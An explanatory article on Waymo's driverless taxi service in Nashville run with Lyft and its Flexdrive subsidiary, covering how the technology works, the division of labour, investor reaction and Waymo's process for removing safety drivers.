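# Waymo and Lyft's driverless taxi service in Nashville

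## Waymo, Lyft and driverless taxis before the Nashville plan

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars began driving in Nashville, Tennessee, with nobody behind the wheel on 9 February 2026, and the public could start booking them on 7 April, as Nashville Scene reported. Waymo's partner in the city is Lyft, the second-largest American ride-hailing company. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive looks after the cars, and since September 2026 riders have been able to book them on Lyft's app as well as Waymo's.

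For passengers, the service works much like any other ride-hailing service. They request a car on a phone, and the trip must start and end inside the service area, which Waymo has mapped. The car is an electric Jaguar I-PACE with no one in the driver's seat.

### What Level 4 means

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. Most driver-assistance systems in private cars are Level 2, including some that their makers advertise as self-driving. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take the wheel when the system prompts. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits and must bring the car to a safe stop without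 human help if something breaks or it reaches those limits. At Level 5, the system does all the driving without those limits.

Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they can drive themselves only under certain conditions. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Lyft (2020) gave time of day, weather, terrain and road features as ordinary examples, and toll booths, overhanging vegetation and local social norms as more unusual ones. The boundary of a service area is another such limit.

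A car's automation level describes what its system can do, not who is in the front seat. Companies test Level 4 cars with a safety driver, a trained employee behind the wheel who can take over. A smooth ride with a safety driver is weaker evidence that the system drives well than a smooth ride without one, because the safety driver may have prevented a problem.

The industry disagrees about whether a company can reach Level 4 by steadily improving a Level 2 product. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that route "a false summit", arguing that human supervisors unconsciously smooth over situations the software would otherwise have to handle alone. The argument is reasonable, but Waymo has a stake in it because Tesla, a competitor, built its robotaxi software from a driver-assistance product.

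### How the Waymo Driver works

Waymo calls its combined sensors, computers and software the "Waymo Driver". The Jaguars carry the fifth generation, which Waymo (2020) introduced at half the cost of the fourth. A cheaper sixth generation was due to start driverless operation in February 2026, according to Waymo (2026), but the Nashville service used the Jaguars. Nearly all public information about how the system works comes from Waymo.

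Before offering rides in a new city, Waymo maps its lane markers, stop signs, curbs and crosswalks in fine detail. On the road, the onboard computer compares sensor data with this map to locate the car exactly, since GPS can lose its signal. Because the map already contains the permanent features of a street, the computer can use its processing power for what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

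Three kinds of sensor supply the live picture:

- **Cameras**, 29 of them on each Jaguar, pick up color and text, which the software needs for traffic lights and signs.
- **Lidar** sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by day or night. Driving Vision News describes one unit on the roof and four on the sides for closer objects.
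- **Radar** measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow.

Software combines the readings, identifies each object and predicts what it might do next. The predictions differ for cyclists and cars. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, for example, the system has to allow for several paths, including one in which the cyclist swings out into the lane. The computer then picks a path, a speed and a lane position that leave room for the likely movements of everyone nearby. It repeats these steps continuously as the scene changes.

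Waymo used to have separate programs for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but it has since merged much of that work into a few large models, so its code isn't divided neatly into these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design. One part of the main model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the car should turn around or take another route. Another component uses the results from both parts to produce the predictions and candidate paths. The full model is too big to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behavior.

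It is hard to trace why a large learned model produces a given path. Waymo therefore runs separate software on board that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that risks a collision. This checker also uses AI, so it provides a second check but less assurance than a simple list of rules would. The car also has a second computer that can stop it if the first fails, along with backup steering, braking and power. Waymo's driverless Jaguars need these backups because, unlike Level 2 cars, they have no human driver to take over.

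### Remote assistance

Waymo keeps remote assistance staff on call to provide information or suggest a path when a car's software requests help with an unclear situation. The software continues to drive the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones. After receiving the car's request, an agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, rewinds the video if necessary, and replies which lane the cones close off. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a suggested path. The software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may reject it. If the car stops and cannot continue, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away manually.

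Waymo's remote agents do not steer its cars, and there are too few of them to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent to 43 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously. Some work in the Philippines, which Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) lists among the concerns of members of Congress, though Waymo keeps the team that deals with collisions and emergency services in the United States.

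A ratio like that depends on the cars rarely needing help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo later told California regulators that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. By about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual volume and agents took longer to answer.

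In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that the remote agents are drivers "in a very real sense", while conceding that they do not fully operate the car from afar. The blackout gives this view some support, because when a car waits at a junction for a person's approval, that person makes the decision to proceed, even though the onboard software still steers and brakes. Waymo's claim that the software is always in control is accurate for steering, braking and acceleration, but slightly overstated for the rest.

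### How Waymo reached its riders

Waymo began in 2009 as a secret project inside Google and built its first taxi service in the suburbs southeast of Phoenix, Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported that Waymo gave free rides there from April 2017, admitted a limited number of paying customers in December 2018, and still had a safety driver on hand when it demonstrated the service in April 2019. Brasuell (2020) reported in *Waymo One Now Offering Fully Autonomous Rides to the General Public* that the company opened driverless rides to the general public on 8 October 2020. When Waymo announced the Nashville plan in *Bringing fully autonomous rides to Nashville, in partnership with Lyft* (2025), it was providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

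How people booked those rides depended on where they lived. In the Bay Area and Los Angeles, they used Waymo's app. In Austin and Atlanta, where service began in 2025, they could get a Waymo only through Uber, the largest American ride-hailing company, according to Mathews's *Waymo says it will partner with Lyft for a robotaxi debut* (2025). Both options were available in Phoenix. Waymo (2023) announced that from October 2023, Uber customers there who requested an ordinary ride might be offered a Waymo, which they could accept. The arrangement was always small, with just over a dozen vehicles, and Uber had wound it down by the end of June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026).

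Waymo also varied how it serviced its cars, running its own depots in some cities and hiring outside fleet companies in others, according to Transport Topics' *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026* (2025). For Nashville it chose a new combination, with its own app first, Lyft's app later, and Flexdrive in charge of the depot.

### Lyft and the 2019 trial

Lyft's app matches passengers with people who drive their own or rented cars. In the late 2010s the company pursued self-driving cars both by developing its own technology, in a unit that PYMNTS calls Level 5 (after the highest level on the SAE scale of driving automation), and by opening its app to other companies' vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that Logan Green, then Lyft's chief executive, described a deal with Waymo as one "prong" of that strategy. In 2021 Lyft sold Level 5 to a subsidiary of Toyota, after which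 it could offer robotaxis only through other companies. It still had Flexdrive, which rents cars to ride-hailing drivers at 24 American locations and was already doing so in Nashville.

Lyft's app offered rides in Waymo cars in metro Phoenix in 2019, which complicates the claim, often made about the Nashville service, that it is the first commercial deployment of Waymo cars on Lyft's network. The two companies had worked together since 2017. In May 2019 Waymo announced in *Partnering with Lyft to serve more riders in Metro Phoenix* (2019) that it would put 10 vehicles on Lyft's app over the following months. The first ones, Chrysler Pacifica minivans, entered service on 27 June and covered parts of Chandler, Mesa, Tempe and Gilbert. KTAR News reported in *Waymo, Lyft partnership to offer self-driving rides in Phoenix area debuts* that 10 were in service on the first day, while Leftlane News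 reported 10 or fewer in *Waymo begins offering rides via Lyft* (2019). Lyft (2019) confirmed the launch to investors on its next earnings call.

The trial was small, but it widened access. Waymo's own app then served only about 1,000 approved riders, while anyone in the area with the Lyft app could pick a Waymo for an eligible trip. Niedermeyer (2019), in *Autonomous Waymo Vans Now Available On The Lyft App In Phoenix, Arizona*, called it the first time the company had made its vehicles available to the general public, and suspected that Waymo also wanted to keep its Arizona fleet busier than its approved riders could.

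The vans had safety drivers, according to both the Associated Press story on the companies' announcement, *Lyft teams up with Google's Waymo to offer self-driving car rides* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019), and Fronteras Desk's launch-day story, *Lyft Riders In Phoenix Area Can Now Pick Waymo Self-Driving Vans*.

The Phoenix passengers probably paid for their rides, although Lyft does not say so explicitly about the Waymo vans. Waymo's announcement does not mention fares, and the companies did not disclose the terms of their deal. The best evidence is a 2020 filing in which Lyft complained to California regulators that the state banned fares in its self-driving pilots. Lyft said this was a reason it had launched its first public pilots with partners in Nevada and Arizona, where no such ban applied, and cited the Waymo trial as an example. It added that its partners wanted to learn how sensitive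 riders were to price, which is difficult to study with free rides.

In March 2020 Waymo suspended its rides with safety drivers because of the coronavirus and kept only the fully driverless ones, according to Engadget's *Waymo goes dark except for fully driverless rides* (2020). That would have taken the Lyft vans off the road if they were still running. The Associated Press, in The Independent's *Waymo's robotaxi expansion will get a Lyft in Nashville next year*, says the arrangement with Lyft ended once Waymo had finished its Phoenix tests and opened driverless rides to everyone on its own app.

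Transport Topics, carrying a Bloomberg report, was therefore wrong to call Nashville the "first tie-up" between the companies. The car-parts company Aptiv also had self-driving BMWs on Lyft's app in Las Vegas more than a year before Waymo's Phoenix vans. Motional (2020), the joint venture that took over Aptiv's fleet, counted more than 100,000 paid rides by October 2020. Calling Nashville the "first commercial deployment" is defensible only if "commercial" means a full-scale service rather than a trial. If it means that passengers pay, the Phoenix service probably qualified in 2019. Mathews's wording, "first major commercial partnership", is safer. However these terms are defined, Nashville is the first place where someone could open Lyft's app and get a Waymo with nobody behind the wheel.

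## The September 2025 agreement and its division of work

Waymo and Lyft announced the Nashville plan on 17 September 2025, each on its own website. Waymo said it would start operating driverless cars in the city "in the coming months" and open the service to the public in 2026. Riders would book through Waymo's app at first, and could also use Lyft's as the service grew. Lyft (2025) said bookings on its app would start later in 2026, though Waymo would not give Mathews a date. When public rides began in April 2026, Waymo (2026) confirmed that riders would be able to book through Lyft's app later that year.

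Neither announcement gave a fleet size. Axios' *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis are coming to Nashville in 2026* reported that Waymo planned to grow the fleet to hundreds of cars over time, with no deadline. A Lyft spokesperson told Mathews that this was a "multi-year partnership" and that both companies hoped to work together in more cities. Nicole Gavel, Waymo's head of business development, also expected the arrangement to grow, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal. The announcements omit how many years the agreement runs, how many cars Waymo must supply and how either company can end it, so it is hard to tell how firmly the two are committed to each other.

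### Who does what

Broadly, Waymo supplies the self-driving cars, and Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive keeps them roadworthy. In the announcement, Lyft listed Flexdrive's duties as vehicle maintenance, infrastructure and depot operations, but left many details unspecified.

In *Flexdrive by Lyft's Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*, Flexdrive's chief executive, Parks (2026), described a depot for servicing and charging the cars, with smaller sites around the service area for quick cleaning and charging. The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville* gave the fullest account of the split in September 2026, reporting that Waymo owns the cars and keeps the software, sensors and regulatory approvals, while Lyft handles cleaning, charging, inspections and repairs. Smart Cities Dive also listed roadside assistance among Flexdrive's duties, although neither company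 mentioned it in its announcement.

In the table, "stated" means one of the companies has said so publicly, "reported" means the information comes from a news outlet, and "undisclosed" means the companies' announcements do not mention the point.

| Task | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the cars | Waymo | Reported: The Next Web |
| Driving | Waymo, through the Waymo Driver | Stated: Waymo |
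| Regulatory approvals | Waymo | Reported: The Next Web |
| Remote assistance | Presumably Waymo, as in its other cities | Undisclosed for Nashville |
| Charging | Flexdrive | Stated: Parks |
| Cleaning | Flexdrive | Stated: Parks |
| Inspections | Flexdrive | Reported: The Next Web |
| Maintenance | Flexdrive | Stated: Lyft |
| Repairs | Flexdrive | Reported: The Next Web |
| Roadside assistance | Flexdrive | Reported: Smart Cities Dive |
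| Building the depot | Lyft | Stated: Lyft |
| Setting fares | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Helping riders | Waymo on its own app; both companies on Lyft's | Stated: Waymo and Lyft |
| Paying for a crash | Unknown | Undisclosed |

Lyft has told investors that Flexdrive will manage a "shared fleet". In context, "shared" appears to mean that the cars serve riders on both apps, not that the companies own them jointly. Waymo's ownership of the cars fits the industry's general pattern. Lyft wrote on its website that the companies that built the technology own most self-driving cars today, and predicted that large asset-management firms would buy fleets of their own later. As the owner, Waymo bears the cost when an expensive car sits idle, which gives it a reason to want a second source of passengers.

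It is unclear how Waymo and Flexdrive divide sensor repairs. Flexdrive handles jobs such as replacing tires and Waymo handles the driving software, but either could be responsible for a scratched lidar cover or a misaligned camera. Parks wrote that both companies administer the technical and training requirements for the work. Flexdrive's technicians most likely do routine jobs using Waymo's procedures and pass harder faults to Waymo's specialists, though neither company has confirmed this in its announcements.

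When one of its cars gets stuck, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away. According to Smart Cities Dive, that crew works for Flexdrive in Nashville. If so, when a car blocks a junction, a Waymo agent would diagnose the problem remotely and a Flexdrive employee would go out to move the car.

Riders who book through Waymo deal only with Waymo, while those who book through Lyft deal with both companies. Waymo's *Contact Support* page offers help through a button on the in-car screen, chat, email and telephone. Lyft riders must first accept Waymo's terms of service, according to Lyft's instructions for these rides, and can then reach a person through either Lyft's app or Waymo's screen in the car.

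When the companies announced the deal, Waymo declined to tell Bloomberg what it would charge or whether fares would differ between the apps, and Gavel said more details would come the next year. The Next Web later reported that Lyft passengers pay nothing extra if they get a Waymo, but that does not show which company sets the fare or how they divide it.

The companies' announcements also leave out insurance and the cost of crashes. Because the work is divided, either company could be at fault in a collision, Waymo for a software error or Flexdrive for a badly fitted brake part. A contract can settle how the two companies split the cost, but state law governs an injured person's claim.

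### One fleet for two apps

Lyft calls the technical link between the apps a "dynamic marketplace integration". Waymo makes its cars available for ride requests on both its own app and Lyft's. "Dynamic" means that no car is permanently assigned to either app. A Jaguar might carry a Waymo customer to a hotel and then pick up a Lyft customer nearby.

A shared fleet could serve more riders than one divided between the two apps. Suppose there are 100 cars, and at some hour Waymo's riders want 70 and Lyft's riders want 30. If each app had a fixed 50 cars, the companies could serve only 80 requests, because 20 Waymo customers would be waiting while 20 cars reserved for Lyft stood empty. With a shared fleet, they could serve all 100. The companies are trying to raise what they call utilization, the share of a car's available time spent carrying passengers.

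The benefit of sharing the fleet depends on the two apps being busy at different times or in different places. When a concert on Broadway ends and many people want rides at once, sharing adds no cars, and the companies need a rule for which app's customer gets the nearest one. They did not publish one when they announced the deal. A year later, Jeremy Bird, a Lyft executive vice president, told Axios that the choice depends on factors including location, distance and available supply.

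Customers who request a ride in Waymo's app get a Waymo or wait for one, while Lyft's app may assign them a Waymo or a human driver. Lyft can therefore still serve its customers when Waymo has no cars to spare, and Waymo can vary how many cars it offers without leaving Lyft's riders stranded. According to Lyft's description of the integration, Waymo decides how many cars to offer. Neither announcement guaranteed Lyft a minimum number of cars or rides.

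Waymo's exclusive arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta avoids dividing the cars between two apps, and Uber's app is so large that it may keep them just as busy. The disadvantage for Waymo is that the passengers are Uber's customers. In Nashville, Waymo could build up its own customers for months before Lyft's customers joined them, and keep serving both groups afterward.

### Flexdrive before the robotaxis

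Flexdrive opened its first fleet-management site in Atlanta in 2016, according to Parks. Lyft bought the company in 2020 to help supply rental cars to its drivers, according to Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026). Lyft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, describes Flexdrive as an "independently managed subsidiary". Flexdrive supplies cars through a program called Express Drive to drivers who have no car or whose car does not meet Lyft's requirements.

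Flexdrive started with the one Atlanta site and grew to roughly 15,000 vehicles, according to Parks. Lyft's Nashville announcement credited it with "over eight years managing 15,000 vehicles", which could be taken to mean that the fleet was this big from the start. Adding even 500 Waymos in Nashville would enlarge the fleet by only about 3%.

Flexdrive runs its fleet with its own software, which Lyft says it built for cars that cover high mileages in ride-hailing. The software has four main functions:

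- **Tracking** shows where each vehicle is in real time.
- **Maintenance alerts** flag a car that needs attention, ideally before it breaks down.
- **Geofencing** draws virtual boundaries on a map, so that the system can register when a car enters or leaves an area. Lyft says this speeds up service.
- **Charge management** plans charging so that cars lose as little working time as possible.

Much of this carries over to robotaxis. A fleet manager has to decide which cars to bring in, and when, without leaving too few on the road at busy hours. Charging an electric car at 3 p.m. can keep it from running low at 7 p.m. and missing the best-paid part of the day. The small charging sites that Parks described also help keep cars available, because a car that can charge near its last passenger's stop spends less time driving empty to the main depot.

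But the driver of a rental car does a lot of the fleet manager's work for free. The driver wipes up a spilled drink, finds a forgotten phone, notices a strange noise from a wheel and takes the car to be charged or refueled. A Waymo has no driver, so although sensors and passengers may report some of these problems, depot staff have to deal with nearly all of them. They also have to clean and check the sensors, which has no equivalent in an ordinary rental fleet.

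Flexdrive had long experience with ride-hailing fleets but was only beginning to work with robotaxis. In November 2025, Lyft listed the robotaxi services that would rely on Flexdrive, and none had started: Waymo's in Nashville, Baidu's in Europe, and one in Dallas with the self-driving technology maker Mobileye and the Japanese trading company Marubeni. Parks acknowledged that running self-driving cars "isn't like managing a traditional fleet", but overstated Flexdrive's experience by writing that Nashville was a place to prove what it already knew how to do.

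The same caution applies to a figure on Lyft's *Autonomous Rides* page, which pitches its services to self-driving companies. The page says that fleets under Lyft's management kept "nearly 90% utilization" on its platform. In car rental, utilization usually means the share of cars rented out. If Lyft is using the word that way, a rented car counts as utilized even when nobody is driving it, and the figure doesn't show how much of the day a robotaxi would spend carrying passengers.

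By April 2026, Flexdrive planned more than 70 full-time jobs in the Nashville area that year for the work, including jobs for technicians, fleet coordinators and maintenance specialists. Parks said that current or former Lyft drivers had taken half of the full-time posts filled so far, and that such drivers would get priority for interviews.

### The depot and the money

Lyft agreed to build the depot and promised in the announcement a "purpose-built" site with charging and service equipment. By April 2026, the plan was for an 80,000-square-foot site with chargers for hundreds of cars, opening that fall.

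Lyft has not disclosed the depot's cost in its main statements about the deal. On the day of the announcement, Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, told Bloomberg Television that the company would fund new facilities by "refactoring" capital set aside for Flexdrive's rental locations and for owning some rental cars, and spending more of it on self-driving fleets. He added that this would not significantly change Lyft's current strategy. Lyft would therefore pay for the depot at least partly by spending less on its older rental business.

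In prepared remarks on its third-quarter results that November, Lyft (2025) named its partnerships with Waymo and Baidu as examples of future investment, again without giving an amount. Its second priority for cash was investing in profitable growth, after keeping enough to operate and meet its debt agreements and before returning money to shareholders. Lyft could afford to build, as it reported more than $1 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) over the previous twelve months and expected to finish buying back $500 million of its own shares by the end of the year.

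The companies have also not disclosed how Lyft earns this money back. Lyft makes most of its revenue from fees and commissions that it collects from drivers, and a Waymo has no driver to charge. Waymo might pay a fixed fee per car, a fee for each hour that a car is available, or Flexdrive's costs plus a margin. For trips on Lyft's app, the companies might also split the fare. Axios reported that Lyft and Waymo had "aligned their incentives" around keeping the cars busy, and Bird said that Lyft would hold itself most accountable for high utilization, whichever app the ride came from. These statements are equally consistent with a payment tied to utilization and a flat fee with performance targets.

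Axios also pointed out that Lyft gets a role in the business "even when a passenger never opens its app", which is probably the most important feature of the deal for Lyft. Flexdrive manages the fleet and has work to do for every car on the road, so it stood to gain from Waymo's growth even during the months when Lyft's app offered no Waymos.

In exchange, Lyft took on a risk described in its annual report. The *Form 10-K* lists Waymo among Lyft's current or potential competitors and warns that partnerships with such companies may suffer from conflicts of interest. It also warns that partners may end or scale back their deals, and Lyft has already had to write down assets when an earlier self-driving partner wound down. These are standard warnings to investors, but they have some force in Nashville because Waymo can move its cars to another city and leave Lyft with a depot wired for hundreds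 of them. The companies did not announce whether the contract protects Lyft against this, for instance with a minimum term or a payment for early exit.

### Why the companies wanted the deal

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that Flexdrive's fleet-management capabilities made Lyft an "ideal partner" for expanding to Nashville. Gavel told Bloomberg that Waymo was exploring "multiple ways to market" to reach more people in more places. It also planned to use the fleet company Moove and the car-rental group Avis in Miami and Dallas. A month before the Nashville announcement, Fortune asked Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo engineering vice president, what the company had learned from its various partnerships, and he replied that it was too early to tell. Waymo had not yet committed to any one model, and Nashville looks like one of several it was trying.

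Lyft had more at stake because it had sold its own self-driving unit and needed partners to offer robotaxis. Mathews wrote that many observers thought Lyft had fallen behind, while Uber already had Waymos on its app in three cities. A deal with the country's leading robotaxi company helped Lyft answer that criticism. It also gave Bird a chance to show what Lyft could contribute besides passengers, such as positioning and maintaining the cars.

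Lyft's executives also made broader economic arguments for driverless cars. On an August 2025 earnings call, Risher said that drivers want to earn more and riders want to pay less, and suggested that cars without drivers could help resolve this conflict, according to Smart Cities Dive. Bird had argued in March that adding cars of any kind shortens waiting times, which leads people to take more rides and creates more work for drivers. These arguments are in tension, because Risher's depends on saving the cost of a driver, while Bird's depends on demand growing enough that drivers are no worse off. Both can hold while robotaxis are a small part of the market, but Bird's becomes harder to sustain as their share grows.

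### How investors reacted

Lyft's shares rose sharply on 17 September, but outlets reported different gains depending on when they checked the price. *Lyft stock surges on Waymo autonomous ride-hailing partnership* (2025), an early story on Investing.com, reported a 25% rise, which probably reflects trading before the market opened. Insurance Journal reported that Lyft rose as much as 16% after the open, reaching its highest level since 2022, and that Uber fell as much as 5.3%. Raghunath (2025), in *Lyft Stock Pops 13% As It Inks Robotaxi Deal With Waymo*, reported a 13% gain and a price of $22.84.

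Over the whole week, Lyft's market value rose by $1.6 billion, or 21% (Denning, 2025). In *Why Are Robotaxis Driving Lyft's $1.6 Billion Gain*, Denning, a Bloomberg columnist, attributed the rise to the Waymo deal and noted that Nashville is a relatively small market. If the fleet reached 500 cars, the gain would equal $3.2 million per car, far more than Lyft could expect to earn by cleaning and charging a car or finding passengers for it. Investors must have been paying for something larger than the Nashville service, such as the prospect of similar deals in other cities or a lower risk that robotaxis would push Lyft out of the market.

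John Colantuoni, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, raised the bank's target for Lyft's share price from $15 to $22 but kept a "Hold" rating, according to TipRanks' *Lyft price target raised to $22 from $15 at Jefferies*. The new target was still slightly below the price the shares had just reached. Colantuoni thought the deal reflected Waymo's wish to avoid depending on a single partner, namely Uber. Jefferies also took Waymo's deals with both companies as support for its view that riders would end up booking self-driving cars through ride-hailing apps. The Nashville terms fit the first idea better than the second, because Waymo had arranged to open with its own app and add Lyft's later.

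## Testing in Nashville and the removal of the safety driver, March 2025 to February 2026

Waymo had been testing in Nashville for about six months when it announced its partnership with Lyft in September 2025. Its cars first appeared there in the last week of March 2025, according to the website of Hughes & Coleman, a law firm. The firm wrongly named Uber as Waymo's partner, but more reliable sources are consistent with its date. Fortune (2025) reported in September that the tests had been going on for several months, and TechYes' *Waymo is live in nashville* (2026), which reproduces an item from The Verge, dates their start to early 2025. Engadget's *Waymo's vehicles are now fully driverless in Nashville* dates their start to the September announcement, which is about six months too late.

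### The stages of a city launch

Waymo (2023) describes a first stage in which trained staff manually drive a small fleet, closed to the public, in a new city. They collect data for the detailed map and record how local traffic behaves. Engineers can use the recordings for years, replaying them in simulation to see what a newer version of the Waymo Driver would have done on the same street.

Next, the cars drive themselves with a safety driver behind the wheel. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that any move to a new way of operating requires a formal decision that the system is ready. The decision to start this stage is less demanding than the decision to remove the safety driver, since a person can still prevent a crash.

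The second stage tests whether software that works in other cities also works in Nashville. Waymo's engineers focus on the moments when the safety driver takes over. For each one, they simulate what the car would have done without the intervention and how nearby road users would have reacted. If the simulation ends in a collision, they estimate how severe it would have been. Webb and colleagues consider this evidence highly credible because the software was driving for nearly all of the trip. The weak point is that the engineers have to model how other road users would have reacted.

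Waymo's cars were driving themselves in Nashville by January 2026, though the company's September announcement does not give a start date. A federal crash report that Waymo filed that January, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the fifth-generation system and a test driver in the vehicle. At 8:37 on a clear evening, a Waymo stopped at an intersection was in a collision with an SUV. The SUV's airbags inflated, and nobody reported an injury. A stationary car is less likely to have caused a crash, though it can contribute by stopping abruptly or in a bad place.

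A test fleet cannot drive far enough to measure its rate of serious crashes directly. If 50 test cars each drove 100 miles a day for 200 days, they would cover 1 million miles. If human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles, a system as safe as a human would have an 82% chance of finishing that test without one, and a system twice as dangerous would have a 67% chance. A clean record from a test of that size is therefore weak evidence about the risk of serious crashes, and Waymo has to rely on simulation and on its record elsewhere.

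In the third stage, driverless operation, nobody in the car can correct a mistake or deal with a failure. Before Waymo allows this, its staff must examine what happens when the car has to stop safely by itself, for example after a computer or brake fails. Webb and colleagues wrote that driverless operation should start small, in both area and volume, and grow as the system performs as expected.

Waymo wrote in December 2025 that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can reproduce the range of situations a car encounters when it drives itself without a safety driver. That is a good reason to start with few cars, but it also means that the first driverless months in a city are still partly a test, carried out among people who have not agreed to take part.

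The first passengers are usually Waymo's own employees. Wessling (2025) reported this sequence for Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*. On 8 July, Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026) that it planned the same for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Nashville most likely followed this pattern in the eight weeks between 9 February and the first public rides. Employee rides let Waymo test things it cannot test with an empty car, such as whether passengers can find the car, whether it drops them off somewhere sensible and whether they can reach support.

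### How Waymo decides that a city is ready

Waymo's standard for going driverless is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry and regulatory definitions of safety. The standard allows for some crashes, and the hard part is deciding how much risk is reasonable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), published in May 2025 during the Nashville tests, gives the twelve criteria that Waymo uses.

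Six of the criteria concern how the car drives:

- how well it avoids collisions in staged conflicts that other road users start;
- how many collisions it would have per million miles, at each level of severity, compared with human drivers;
- how often it stops, slows down or gets stranded when it should not;
- how well it follows the rules of the road;
- how it behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists;
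- how it handles the situations most likely to cause severe injuries.

The other six cover hazards in the whole system (including its hardware), cybersecurity, proof that each engineering requirement has passed its checks, the handling of software bugs, the tracking of unresolved risks, and the monitoring of cars already on the road.

Waymo combines closed-course tests with simulation to assess its collision-avoidance criterion. Its staff stage conflicts on a test track, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked truck, and use mannequins or purely synthetic scenes when a real staging would be too dangerous. They then turn the scenarios into simulations, so that they can test each new software version on thousands of them in hours, according to Waymo (2022). They also use the track to check the simulator, because its results are worthless if, for instance, a simulated car brakes harder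 than a real Jaguar can.

Waymo compares the outcomes with a model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The modeled driver is sober and always watching the danger, which makes it a tougher standard than the average motorist. Waymo reported in 2022 that its system matched or outperformed NIEON at avoiding collisions overall, including those that could cause serious injury. But Waymo scores the scenarios in groups. According to Favarò and colleagues, each scenario adds to or subtracts from its group's score, so the system can pass a group while doing worse than NIEON in some of that group's scenarios.

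Engineers choose the scenarios to suit the conditions in which the cars will operate. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), they run the tests before Waymo decides to go driverless, and Waymo may change the scope or scale of the operation based on the results.

Waymo also simulates ordinary driving. Webb and colleagues describe "simulated deployments", in which engineers test how the system would perform without safety drivers in a particular place. They count crashes, broken road rules and trips the car fails to finish. By 2020, Waymo was simulating millions of driverless miles every day. On 6 February 2026, three days before the change in Nashville, it introduced a new simulator called the Waymo World Model and said its system had driven billions of virtual miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving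 Simulation* (2026).

Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" (the software that grades the driving) from the same underlying AI model. Waymo presents this as a strength because an improvement to the model helps all three, but they could also share the model's errors. If the model inaccurately represents how an unusual vehicle moves, the simulator may portray that movement wrongly and the Critic may fail to detect that the car handled it badly. Driving on the city's real roads is the best protection against this.

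Comparison with earlier cities has become a larger part of the evidence. Waymo had driven 74,000 miles without a safety driver when Webb and colleagues described the method in 2020, and nearly 200 million by February 2026. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that the company compares the system's driving in each new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local differences and adjusts the software where necessary. It also says that the company finds fewer of these differences with every city, and that removing the safety driver is now routine. This is believable for lane changes and left turns, which are much the same everywhere, but the comparison is less reassuring for a hazard that the earlier cities rarely had.

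Three levels of staff take part in the final decision. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report on the new release, a steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives approves or rejects it. No formula combines the results of the twelve methods. Favarò and colleagues write that a release rarely fails because of one bad indicator, though a single event has blocked a deployment.

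The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, and cap the miles the fleet may drive in each city. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the cars may drive in the same range of rainfall, but one gets heavier or less predictable rain. The Board might allow fewer miles in that city until it has more evidence.

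The published method is thorough, but outsiders cannot check whether Nashville passed. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Webb and colleagues say the individual test scenarios are proprietary. The people who write the safety case (the documented argument that the process works) are independent of those who run the tests, but they also work for Waymo. In some places a regulator would also review the evidence, but Tennessee requires no special state permit and does not let Nashville set its own rules, so the decision to remove the safety driver was Waymo's.

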